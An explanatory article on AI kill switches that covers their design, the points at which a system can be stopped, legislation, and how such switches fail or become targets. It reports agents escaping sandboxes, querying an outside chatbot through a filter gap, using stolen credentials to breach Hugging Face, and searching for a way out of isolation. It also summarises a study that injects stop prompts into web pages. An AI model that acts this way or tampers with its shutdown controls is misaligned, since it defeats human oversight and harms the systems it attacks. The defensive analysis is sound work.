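# Kill switches for AI systems: design, place in a security programme, and institutional checks

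## What an AI kill switch is

An AI kill switch is a means of stopping an AI system quickly in an emergency. Engineers and legislators also call it a shutdown capability. It can take several forms. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) gives the examples of an emergency shutdown under human control and a permission control that removes a system's internet access. The name comes from industrial machinery. Politicians and journalists also use it for the legal power to order a shutdown, and sometimes for a foreign supplier's ability to withdraw a service. These uses have caused considerable confusion in the debates of 2026.

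### Models, weights and agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Its developer trains it instead of writing rules for its behaviour. During training, a program runs very large amounts of text, images or other data through a network of simple connected units and adjusts the strength of the connections after each mistake. Each strength is a number called a weight. When training ends, the weights are in effect the model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

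Inference is the running of a trained model to produce outputs or actions. For a frontier model, this takes specialised chips, which developers own or rent in data centres. Most users never have a copy of the model's weights. They type into an app or write software that sends requests through an application programming interface (API). The company that runs the model can therefore refuse a request, close an account or stop inference altogether.

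An open-weight model has no such gatekeeper, because its developer has published the weights and anyone can download them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released", and that users can strip out their safeguards more easily and run them where nobody is monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. Even if a company keeps perfect control of its best model, a downloadable model of similar ability could appear within a year or so, and nobody could switch that model off everywhere.

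An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, often over many steps without a person approving each one. The model proposes a step, such as running a command or making a payment. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. Bengio and colleagues see this ability to act directly on whatever the agent connects to as the important difference from earlier generative AI. A chatbot's bad answer does harm only after a person uses it, but an agent may have deleted files by the time anyone reads the log, and stopping inference will not restore them. Bengio and colleagues set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including interruptibility, human oversight and least privilege (giving an agent no more access than its task requires).

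### The emergency stop and the dead man's switch

Industrial machines commonly have two ways of stopping. An ordinary shutdown turns the systems off in sequence and leaves the machine undamaged. An emergency stop aborts the operation at once. Its designers accept that this may damage the equipment because preventing injuries to workers matters more, and they make it simple enough for a panicked operator or a bystander to use.

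The analogy between AI and industrial machinery is imperfect. Stopping a lathe abruptly can damage the lathe, but when a company stops inference abruptly, the weights remain intact in storage and the harm falls on whoever was relying on the service.

An emergency stop also needs a person to notice the danger and decide to act. Machine-safety standards therefore treat it as a complement to guards and barriers, which protect workers without anyone having to make a decision. Engineers usually wire the button as a normally closed circuit, so that a broken wire stops the machine instead of disabling the button. The drawback is that this design occasionally shuts down a machine when there is no emergency.

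A dead man's switch acts when a signal stops, whereas a kill switch in the strict sense acts only when someone triggers it. On many trains, the driver has to keep pressure on a handle or pedal, or the power cuts out and the brakes come on. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a credential that expires every hour unless a person renews it, which would cover the case where nobody is watching. But a false signal can defeat a dead man's switch. In the Waterfall rail disaster south of Sydney in 2003, the driver died of a heart attack and the weight of his body kept the pedal down. Many modern trains add a vigilance system, which applies the brakes unless the driver responds to a regular prompt. An AI credential would have the same weakness as the pedal if someone automated the hourly renewal for convenience, because it would then stay valid with nobody watching.

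### Three meanings of the term

Strictly speaking, an AI kill switch is a technical capability held by whoever runs the system. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, divides it into the means to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut down the whole system.

People also use "kill switch" to mean a government's legal power to order someone to use this capability. The American bill deals with that power in a separate subsection and would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order and officials would gain no direct access to its servers. The effectiveness of a shutdown order therefore depends on the firm's technical ability to carry it out. Without an order, the firm decides for itself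 when to use its switch.

The phrase has a third use in arguments about dependence on foreign technology, where it means the ability of a supplier or state to cut off users in another country. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows British MPs considering this separately from shutdown powers in a debate on 16 June. New clause 12 concerned a ministerial power to direct shutdowns, and new clause 13 concerned a strategy on reliance on foreign technologies. When the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed emergency shutdown powers and called them a "vital safety net", the response reported in ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* was that British firms also needed to rely less on foreign suppliers. A domestic shutdown power helps when a system misbehaves, but not when a foreign supplier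 or state has cut off access to it.

Suppose a software firm finds one of its agents deleting files it should leave alone, and revokes that agent's credentials. This is a technical capability at its narrowest. No official takes part, the underlying model goes on serving everyone else, and the agent itself may still be running, though it can no longer reach the files. This counts as a shutdown if the system is taken to be the agent at work in the firm's files, but not if it is taken to be the model.

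*"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, Sobel's proposed new clause 12, would allow regulations to give the Secretary of State power to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems within them, in an emergency. Because operators hold the controls, the clause also calls for rules on the equipment they must install and the exercises they must run. Closing a whole data centre would cut off unrelated customers with machines there, and it would not stop a copy of the model running in another country.

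A supplier may also withdraw a model from customers abroad, even if the model has done nothing dangerous and continues to run at home. The supplier would probably use the same access controls as in an emergency. An engineer looking only at the servers might see no difference from an emergency shutdown, but a foreign hospital that had built its appointment system on the model would notice one.

One event can involve all three meanings, as when the US Department of Commerce used an export law in June 2026 to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models made by the American developer Anthropic.

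### Pauses, delays and recalls

A shutdown acts on a running system. In public debate, people confuse it with several other measures, which either don't affect running systems or affect them in a different way.

| Measure | What stops | What may carry on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown | A running system, or access to it | Work on the next model |
| Training pause | The making or further training of a model | Models already in service |
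| Delayed release | Public access to a new model | The developer's own testing and use |
| Product recall | Use of copies that customers already hold | Sale of a corrected version |

The Frontier Act, another bill in the US House, falls mainly in the second row. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Such an order could halt a training run while the company's existing models kept answering requests. The slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in September 2026 also concerned how fast companies develop new capabilities.

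Delaying a model's release keeps it from the public, but it can still do harm if the developer is running it. The OpenAI model behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was still being tested before release (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026).

Recall is the worst fit of the four. A carmaker can ask owners to bring their cars in, but users of a model behind an API have no copy to return, so the company withdraws the service instead, which is a shutdown. Users of an open-weight model do have copies, but the developer cannot get them back.

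### From theory to legislation

Google was working on a kill switch for AI in 2016, and in 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a state bill that would have required one. The subject became more urgent in 2026, after AI agents caused an incident outside the laboratory, the Hugging Face breach. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Their announcement, the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presented the breach and the Commerce Department's improvised use of export law as proof that the danger was "no longer theoretical". British MPs had debated their own shutdown power five weeks before the disclosure,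 so the breach does not explain all of the interest. In September, after researchers had resigned from AI companies with public warnings, Newsom ordered a panel of experts to study the kind of mechanism that the bill he vetoed would have required, The Indian Express (2026) reported. The legislation discussed here has not yet become law. On 26 November the Lieu and Moran bill was in committee, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January.

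### The dispute over the metaphor

Supporters see a switch as the least that the public should expect. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement that advanced models should never go into service "without a reliable off switch". According to the same announcement, no law requires the developers of the most powerful models to maintain a working ability to intervene. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said that brakes allow cars to go fast, and that developers who can stop their agents will win customers in riskier markets. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86% of voters favoured a guaranteed shutdown capability, which is evidence that the idea is popular but not that a switch would work.

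Critics say the image of a big red button is misleading. The Indian Express lists the main objections. AI systems can't be shut off at a single point, because they run in many data centres around the world, with backup systems designed to keep them running through an outage. An abrupt stop could disrupt power grids and financial systems. Hackers might seize control of the switch, and agents might learn to resist it. The image of a button also omits the people who must monitor the agents, decide when to stop them, and have the authority to act. The newspaper attributes the view that kill switches are impractical to "a majority of experts" but cites no survey, so the objections have to be judged on their merits. The objection about scattered data centres applies most to an outsider trying to cut the power, and less to a company that controls all access to its own model.

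Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, objects on nearly opposite grounds. He told NBC News, in remarks that Giella quotes, that AI systems do not yet take over computers on their own and make themselves impossible to turn off. He would rather see lawmakers require monitoring. On this view, the off switch already exists and the worry is premature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives him some support. It found that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control permanently, though it drew on evidence published before December 2025. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents did gain unauthorised access to another company's system, so his argument now depends on his claim that people can still shut such agents down.

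Supporters can accept Gates's point and still want a law, because a company that can stop its model today has no duty to keep that ability. They can also accept some of the critics' points about the button. The American bill calls for officials to consider a graduated response, from slowing a system down, to disabling one of its functions, to shutting it down fully. The measures it lists include switching to a backup system. Gates's preferred remedy does not really compete with theirs, since someone has to detect a problem before anyone can decide to stop the system.

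## The points at which an AI system can be stopped

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that the strongest AI systems run across many servers. Stopping one therefore means taking away something it needs, such as its credentials, its access to a model, its electricity or its chips. Different organisations control these, and cutting off some requires knowing more about the system than cutting off others. Revoking one agent's password disrupts almost nobody else, but it works only if someone has identified the right agent. Switching off a whole building requires much less knowledge but also stops much unrelated work.

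### One agent

The organisation using an agent can end the program that carries out the model's proposals, or it can revoke the credentials that give the agent access to files, payment systems and the model itself. Ending the program stops the agent at once, but many companies set their software to restart after a failure, so the agent may start again. Revoking the credentials leaves the program running but able to do very little. It also disables any copies of the agent that rely on the same credentials.

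If an agent uses an employee's login, revoking the login locks out the employee too. Specialists interviewed in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* therefore recommend giving each agent its own identity, with permissions that the company can withdraw through its cloud provider. One of them also suggests using credentials that expire, which would work like a dead man's switch.

Several companies now sell tools for stopping agents. *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, a guide from the Salesforce company MuleSoft, describes one that works through a gateway between a customer's agents and the models they call. Every request carries a signed token that identifies the agent. One policy on the gateway flags signs of trouble in the traffic, such as a leak of personal data, for a person to review. If the reviewer chooses quarantine, a second policy refuses all further requests from that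 identity, and the agent cannot continue without the model. The reviewer can lift a mistaken quarantine in seconds. Axios quotes the company's claim that the order to stop holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". The guide supports a narrower claim, because the block applies only at gateways where an administrator has installed the policy, and an agent that found another route to a model would keep running.

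In September 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that the security company CrowdStrike had no kill switch in the form customers might expect. In November, CrowdStrike announced a kill switch that lets an administrator terminate an agent, block it from launching again and cut off its access to the company network. At launch the tool stopped agents at a gateway, and termination on the machine where the agent runs was to follow "soon". TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists similar products from Straiker, JetStream Security and Trust3 AI, and related controls from Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco.

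If a gateway runs as ordinary software, an agent that takes over the underlying computer might disable it. NVIDIA (2026) tries to prevent this with Sentry, which runs on a separate processor on the agent's only path to its model. Sentry inspects the traffic on that path and the memory in which the agent runs, so it doesn't depend on the agent's own account of its behaviour. NVIDIA says Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds. Sentry is part of a reference design and needs supported hardware, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), whereas OpenShell, the software layer that isolates agents and limits their access, is open source and can run on other companies' processors.

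Deciding to stop an agent usually takes far longer than shutting it down, so a fast shutdown is of little use if the alert waits overnight for review. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga argues in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time". MuleSoft's tool takes no action until a person has reviewed the flag. Axios reports that OpenAI changed its default after the Hugging Face attack, and staff must now pause any activity that triggers a monitoring alert unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says the monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Trust3 AI's product can act without human review when an agent's security score falls below a set threshold.

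### Accounts and patterns of use

The company that runs a model can refuse requests from one account. Its servers check every request for a valid key, so a revoked key normally stops working at the next request. But the company sees much less than its customer does, so it may be unable to tell which of the customer's fifty agents is causing trouble, and closing the account stops all fifty. If the customer has built a product on the model, the product's users lose access too.

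Blocking a pattern of use means refusing a type of request, such as those that look like attempts to break into a network, no matter who sends it. This still works when an attacker opens new accounts. It also blocks legitimate work that resembles the attack, such as security staff testing their own systems.

### The inference service

Stopping inference for a whole model cuts off everyone who uses it, as happened with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The developer can do this without knowing which user or agent is at fault. If the developer also sells the model through cloud platforms, the instruction has to reach those platforms too. Other models keep running, and copies of the same model may keep running inside the company. The model behind the Hugging Face attack was still in testing, so closing a public service would not have stopped it.

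### Training runs

A developer can halt a training run by stopping the job on its computers. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals, so they normally lose only the work since the last copy.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, distinguish the ability to restrict training from the ability to restrict inference. If a dangerous system already existed, governments would have to concentrate on restricting inference. In practice, training and inference overlap, because developers train agents partly by letting them practise with real tools. Such a training run can cause harm before anyone releases the model, and stopping it is then an emergency measure.

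### Data centres

A data centre's operator can disconnect its network or its power. Cutting the network isolates the system but leaves the machines running, which preserves evidence in their memory. Cutting the power also stops the computation. Either measure disrupts service for the data centre's other customers. An outsider who cuts the public electricity supply may neither isolate nor stop the system for some time, because data centres have backup power.

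Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider shutdown relatively straightforward when an AI system is confined to data centres. In July 2025 they rated data-centre controls as highly ready, meaning that no technological hurdles remained. Their examples include switches for the chips and limits on the connections between them. The rating assumes that someone knows which data centre houses the system. They write that finding copies that have spread to personal computers could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

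### Chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, examined existing proposals to control AI through its hardware. Barnett and colleagues draw on that paper when they name computing power as the main point at which governments could intervene. Anyone can copy software at almost no cost, but advanced AI chips are physical objects made in a limited number of highly specialised factories. A government that controlled the chips could in principle stop a model without access to its weights.

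In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggested a chip that would run only with a valid licence, Axios reports. In a version with periodic renewal, the chip would hold a digitally signed licence with an expiry date and check both the signature and the date before working. To stop the chip, the licensing body would let the licence lapse. The owner could not avoid this by disconnecting the chip from the internet, because the chip would still need the next licence. However, the chip would need a clock that the owner could not set back.

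With a 30-day licence, a chip could go on running a dangerous system for almost a month after the licensing body refused renewal. An hourly licence would stop it quickly, but even a brief failure of the renewal service would halt every chip that depended on it.

Remote disabling would instead let the chip run normally until it received a signed command to stop. The shutdown could be fast, and a server failure would not trigger it by accident. But an owner who expected the command could block it by disconnecting the chip or filtering its traffic. Remote disabling therefore suits emergencies in which the owner cooperates or is taken by surprise, while a licence is better when the owner resists.

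A location check tells the authorities where a chip is, so that they can inspect it or act against its owner, but it doesn't stop the chip by itself. In the version based on "pings", a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A dishonest owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer unless someone has extracted the chip's secret key and is answering from another machine.

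Sources disagree about how much of this technology exists. CNAS said in 2024 that versions of the licensing technology already existed but needed hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. A year later, Barnett and colleagues gave hardware-enabled controls and location tracking their lowest readiness rating, which is for technologies without working prototypes. The two judgements are probably compatible, because existing chips contain some of the parts, but a complete mechanism that can withstand a determined owner is much harder to build.

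The newer evidence on location checks is mostly second-hand. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements before Congress were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the requirements, said NVIDIA's staff had privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

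The Chip Security Act is a bill against smuggling chips to China. *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* (Asianet Newsable) lists its main provisions as location verification, reports of suspected diversion and a study of further safeguards. None of these would switch off a chip. The bill might not lead to new technology either, because the text that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), counts periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism". Rehman, who has no legal training, reads the audits as one of about four options open to the Commerce Department. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed.

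Even a perfect mechanism would cover only new chips at first. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If all the chips added in that time had the mechanism and nobody retired the older ones, chips without it would still provide a tenth of the total computing power. That would constrain anyone trying to train a leading model, but it would be enough to run many copies of an existing one. CNAS also noted that countries with access to these chips would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all of the most advanced ones.

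The table compares the six points. The speeds in its first row are vendors' claims, and the others are estimates based on how the systems work. None of the speeds include the time people need to notice a problem and decide.

| Point | What it cuts | Who controls it | Speed after the decision | What keeps running | Who else is affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | Its program or credentials | The organisation using it | Milliseconds to seconds | The model and other agents | Few people, if the agent has its own identity |
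| Account or pattern of use | One customer, or one type of request | The company running the model | Usually by the next request | The model, for everyone else | Others on the account; people making similar requests for good reasons |
| Inference service | One model, for all users | The developer and any cloud company offering it | Minutes, longer across several platforms | Other models; possibly internal copies | Every user of the model |
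| Training run | Work on a new model | The developer | Minutes | Models already in service | Almost nobody outside the company |
| Data centre | Network or power for a building | The operator | Minutes with the operator's help | Copies elsewhere | Unrelated customers in the building |
| Chip | The ability to compute | Whoever holds the signing key (proposed) | Seconds by command; up to the full licence period by expiry | Chips without the mechanism | Everyone using the affected chips |

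### Slowing, suspending and replacing

A graduated response lets an operator cut off only as much of the system as the fault requires. Bills before Congress would give officials a similar series of options, but each option depends on a control that someone has to build in advance.

The mildest step is throttling, which caps the number of requests or actions per minute. It slows an agent stuck in a loop and gives staff time to investigate. It offers little protection against a single destructive act, since deleting a database may take one command. A stronger step is to disable some of the agent's functions. An operator might remove its access to the internet or to payments but still let it search internal documents. This is possible only if the engineers gave each tool a separate permission, because revoking a single master credential cuts off every tool at once.

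Suspension stops the work but keeps its state. MuleSoft advertises that a customer can pause one session with its state intact, freeze all agents of one type, or halt every agent it runs. Investigators can examine a paused session to see what the agent was about to do, and the work can resume if the alarm was false.

MuleSoft offers a soft full stop, which lets work in progress finish, and a hard one, which interrupts it. If an agent is overspending halfway through a set of travel bookings, a soft stop avoids leaving someone with a flight and no hotel. A hard stop is needed when an agent is copying customer records to an unknown server, because the operator wants to prevent it from finishing.

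With any of these steps, the operator can also redirect requests to a fallback, which may be another model, an earlier version or a person. The operator needs to check the replacement, because an earlier version of the same model may have the same fault, and any replacement may inherit the credentials that made the first agent dangerous.

An operator does not have to start with the mildest step. Trying the measures in order takes time, since staff have to see whether each one has worked before they try the next. With an agent that acts many times a minute, it is probably safer to suspend it first and then restore its functions one by one. This is much less disruptive if the controls are reversible.

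### Stopping an agent from outside

All the controls described so far belong to someone who runs the agent, the model or the machines. The owner of a website that somebody else's agent is attacking has none of them, but can block the agent's traffic, if it is recognisable, and change what the agent reads.

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) distinguishes internal from external switches. An internal switch is part of the model or the system that serves it, and using it requires privileged access. An external switch acts only through the agent's surroundings, such as text on a web page. Attackers hide instructions in web pages to divert agents from their tasks, and an external switch uses the same method, with hidden text meant to make the agent stop.

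Lee and colleagues built KILLBENCH to measure how often this works. They set up agents to carry out harmful tasks on seven websites in a closed test environment. The tasks covered eight subjects, including cybercrime, harassment and the collection of personal data, and the researchers worded them in 550 ways designed to get round a model's safety training. They put a stopping signal on the second page each agent visited. They also ran 250 harmless tasks to see whether the signal stopped legitimate agents.

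The agents ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, two open-weight models (Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6), and a version of Qwen without its safety training. Some agents worked from text alone, and others also used images. In one set-up, the agent had instructions to ignore any stopping signal.

Models sometimes refuse a harmful task before they reach the signal, and those refusals should not count as successes for the signal. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate the success rate as *K* / (1 − *R*), where *K* is the share of all runs that halt when the model first encounters the signal and *R* is the share that the model refuses beforehand. If a model refuses half of all runs before reaching the signal and halts at the signal in another quarter, the success rate is 50%.

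The comparison covered four signals. The first three were a direct command, a legal warning that cites real statutes, and a string of characters that a program optimised against a different model. The fourth, AutoGuard, is a text that an automated search selected for how well it persuades a model that its task is illegitimate.

| Signal | Average success rate against harmful runs | Harmless tasks completed (GPT-5.2 only) |
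| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that external switches are feasible against models with safety training, and their best result, a 98% success rate for AutoGuard with Grok-4.3, shows that the method can work. Averages matter more for an emergency device, however, and the better signals failed in over half of the runs that reached them. Averaged over all the signals, success rates ranged from 46% for GPT-5.2 to 9% for Gemma 4. When the agent had orders to ignore stopping signals, which a malicious operator would presumably give, AutoGuard's rate fell to 16% and the direct command's to 8%.

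Both methods also stop harmless agents, which is as serious a problem. The direct command stopped nearly all legitimate work, and AutoGuard stopped most of it. Lee and colleagues suggest that websites could limit this by placing the signal only on sensitive pages, such as payment or bulk download pages.

In ordinary use the success rates would probably be lower, because the test ensured that every agent that reached the second page read the signal, and a real agent might never visit that page. The researchers ran each combination only once, tested only web agents, and did not measure whether the harmful tasks achieved their aim. Losing its model would stop an agent even if it disregarded a written signal, but the researchers did not test gateways or shutdowns by the model's provider, so the low rates are no evidence against those.

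### The same agent on a hosted model and on open weights

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to check invoices, and the agent begins copying customer records to a server abroad. The agent runs on the wholesaler's computers and calls a model hosted on the model developer's machines.

The wholesaler can end the program, revoke the agent's credentials and block its requests at a gateway. If it acts too late, the agent may already have copied its program to other machines, but those copies still need the model for every step. If they use the wholesaler's account, the developer can stop them all by closing it. If they use keys stolen from other customers, the developer can close those accounts too, block the pattern of use or suspend the model. If those measures fail, the model can still be stopped at the data centre. The developer's control weakens only if the copies switch to a different model.

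If the wholesaler instead runs the same agent on a downloaded open-weight model of similar ability, the developer can no longer intervene, because no request reaches its servers. The wholesaler's own controls still work, and it can now also stop inference on its own machine without affecting anybody else's customers. Open weights are therefore not much of an obstacle for an operator who notices the problem and wants to stop it.

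The ways to stop the agent change once it has copied the weights along with its program. If the copies run on rented computers, each cloud company can close the account or disconnect the machine, but someone must first trace the copy and persuade the company to act. A large model needs several specialised chips, which limits where it can run, but smaller models fit on a good personal computer. The wholesaler, the developer and the cloud companies cannot shut down a copy there, although its victims can still revoke stolen passwords and block its traffic. The same would be true of a closed model whose weights had leaked, or of an open-weight model that a criminal had downloaded.

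Chip controls could in theory reach such copies, but only those running on chips that had the controls, and Barnett and colleagues gave restrictions on consumer hardware their lowest readiness rating. Designing models to run only on particular hardware would make stolen weights much less useful, but they gave it the same rating. For a system that has already spread widely, they list three measures for further research: shutting down parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and using pervasive cyber weapons. They do not know whether any of these would work.

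## How a shutdown mechanism should be built

When an AI system runs on machines that its operator controls, whether it stops on command depends largely on how engineers built the switch. A well-documented recent example is *Control Room*, which OpenAI announced on 9 November 2026 to track and stop the models in its research infrastructure. Raj (2026) explains how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Every research job receives an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the number to the inference engine (the software that runs the model), which checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a researcher or an automated monitor has ended the job, the engine refuses the request. OpenAI reports that output stops within 35 seconds of the instruction.

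### A separate command path

The command path should share as little as possible with the system it has to stop. Otherwise an agent that takes over the system's machines, or a fault that overloads them, can disable the switch as well. OpenAI put its check in the few centrally maintained routes that carry all of its research inference, rather than in the code of each experiment, which researchers write themselves and change often. The check therefore works even if an experiment's own code is broken, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. The experiment's program may go on running after the stop, but it gets nothing more from the model.

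An emergency shutdown path needs its own credentials and network connection, with enough spare capacity to work when everything else is overloaded. An outage at OpenAI in December 2024 illustrates the danger of sharing a path with routine administration. OpenAI runs its models on clusters of computers, each with a control plane for administration and a data plane that does the work. New monitoring software overloaded the control planes, which locked engineers out of the tools they needed to remove it. The company's services were degraded or unavailable for more than four hours. A shutdown order that relied on those control planes would probably not have gone through.

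### What a stop should leave behind

Designers have to define a safe state for each service before an emergency, because stopping at an arbitrary moment can create new danger. For a chatbot, refusing new requests is usually enough. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) points out that some tasks, such as driving, have to pass to a specialised system after a shutdown. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* describes an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system, where stopping the agent may not cancel the payment. For the wholesaler's invoice agent described earlier, a safe state might mean that the agent takes no new steps, its credentials no longer work, and the bank holds any payment that has not yet gone out.

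The mechanism should also preserve the model's weights and the logs. Without them, investigators may be unable to tell whether the model, its instructions or a stolen password caused the problem, and the developer may restart the system with the same fault. Investigators need the exact version of the weights, because an updated model may behave differently. The logs should go to storage that the agent cannot alter. The American bill would require companies to keep both weights and operational records after an order, Anadolu Agency reports.

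Investigators also need a way to read the logs. When Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the records of the July attack, commercial AI models refused to process them on safety grounds, according to AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box*. The team used open-weight models on its own machines instead. An operator can check for such refusals before an incident by running an old attack log through its tools.

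### Confirmation and restart

A "stopped" message on a screen is weak evidence that a system has stopped. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a gap in its network filtering to query an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic stop that staff expected did not happen, and there was confusion about whether to stop the run. Staff ended it by hand two and a half hours later, Diario TI reports. A working 35-second stop would have fixed the mechanical failure but not the confusion about whether to use it.

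Confirmation that a shutdown worked should come from a source other than the switch. An operator can check whether the inference engines have produced any more output for the job, whether anyone has used the agent's credentials since the stop, and whether the agent's machines are still sending traffic. The operator also has to look for work that never passed through the switch. OpenAI says it continuously searches for models running outside Control Room. Under the American bill, a company would have to confirm that it had carried out an order, and officials could verify this through audits and on-site inspections.

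Restarting everything at once can cause a second incident. In one of OpenAI's outages, a protective control had paused changes to how the company allocated computing capacity among its models. Automated systems kept queuing changes during the pause, based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took several inference engines out of service, and the disruption lasted about 30 minutes. An agent's queue might contain the actions that led to the shutdown, so someone should review or empty it before restarting the agent.

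After the July attack, OpenAI paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one by one, resuming some under the new controls and requiring further changes to others. After a second pause in September, training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

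Even a well-built switch becomes less reliable over time. A developer adds a cloud platform, a key-holder leaves, or a new version of an agent uses a credential that nobody has added to the shutdown list. Regular live tests reveal these problems before the switch is needed in an emergency.

### Stop signals and lapsing permissions

A system can run until it receives a signal to stop, or it can run only while it holds a current permission. With the first design, the system keeps running if the signal doesn't arrive. The second works like a dead man's switch. In Control Room, for example, the engines refuse all requests if the service fails.

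| Event | Stop signal | Lapsing permission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network fails, no emergency | System keeps running | False shutdown when the permission expires |
| Network fails during an emergency | Missed stop | System stops when the permission expires |
| Attacker blocks messages | Nobody can stop the system | False shutdown |
| Attacker forges a message | False shutdown | System keeps running on a forged renewal |

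A system that can run only while its permission is renewed will still stop if the network fails, but it may shut down needlessly. Suppose a permission lasts 60 seconds and the controller renews it every 20. A ten-second network break has no effect, but a five-minute break stops the system within a minute, even if nothing is wrong. If the system relied on a stop signal instead, users would not notice the five-minute break, but nobody could stop the system until the network recovered.

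The tradeoff depends on how often the connection breaks and how often emergencies occur. If breaks longer than a minute happen once a month and real emergencies once in five years, lapsing permission causes about 60 false shutdowns per emergency, while a stop signal causes none of them. If the network is down 0.1% of the time and outages are unrelated to emergencies, a stop signal also misses only one emergency in a thousand. But an agent or attacker that can break the connection will do so when the stop signal is needed, so lapsing permission is much safer for a system that might attack its own controls.

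As with chip licences, a longer permission lets the engines keep running through longer network breaks but delays a real stop. Control Room's 35-second delay comes from caching, in which an engine reuses a recent answer instead of asking again for every request. Raj reports that OpenAI is trying to cut the delay to zero. That might leave the engines unable to tolerate even a brief interruption, unless the company adds a backup.

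OpenAI uses Control Room only for research, where a false shutdown mostly wastes staff time and computing power. The company has separate tools for taking down the models it offers to the public. When The Insider reported on the launch, refusal during an outage already applied to frontier research and was due to cover the rest within days.

The same principle can apply to human decisions. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for monitoring alerts makes stopping the default if nobody replies. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

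### The switch as a target

Attackers have reason to target a kill switch, because operating it can cause an outage and disabling it can keep a dangerous system running. In July, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers. The same method could reach a switch if its keys were on a network that agents could search. Keeping the keys on separate physical devices makes this harder. OpenAI has also said that earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their isolated environment, but a newer model often kept looking for a way out. Engineers should expect such a model to try to tamper with the switch more than once.

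Digital signatures protect against forged orders, because a valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved that exact instruction. An attacker could still record a genuine order and send it again months later, so each order needs a serial number and an expiry time, and the machines should reject any serial number they have already received. A signature also cannot show whether the signer was coerced or deceived, so for a large shutdown, the company can call the sender back on a phone number it already has.

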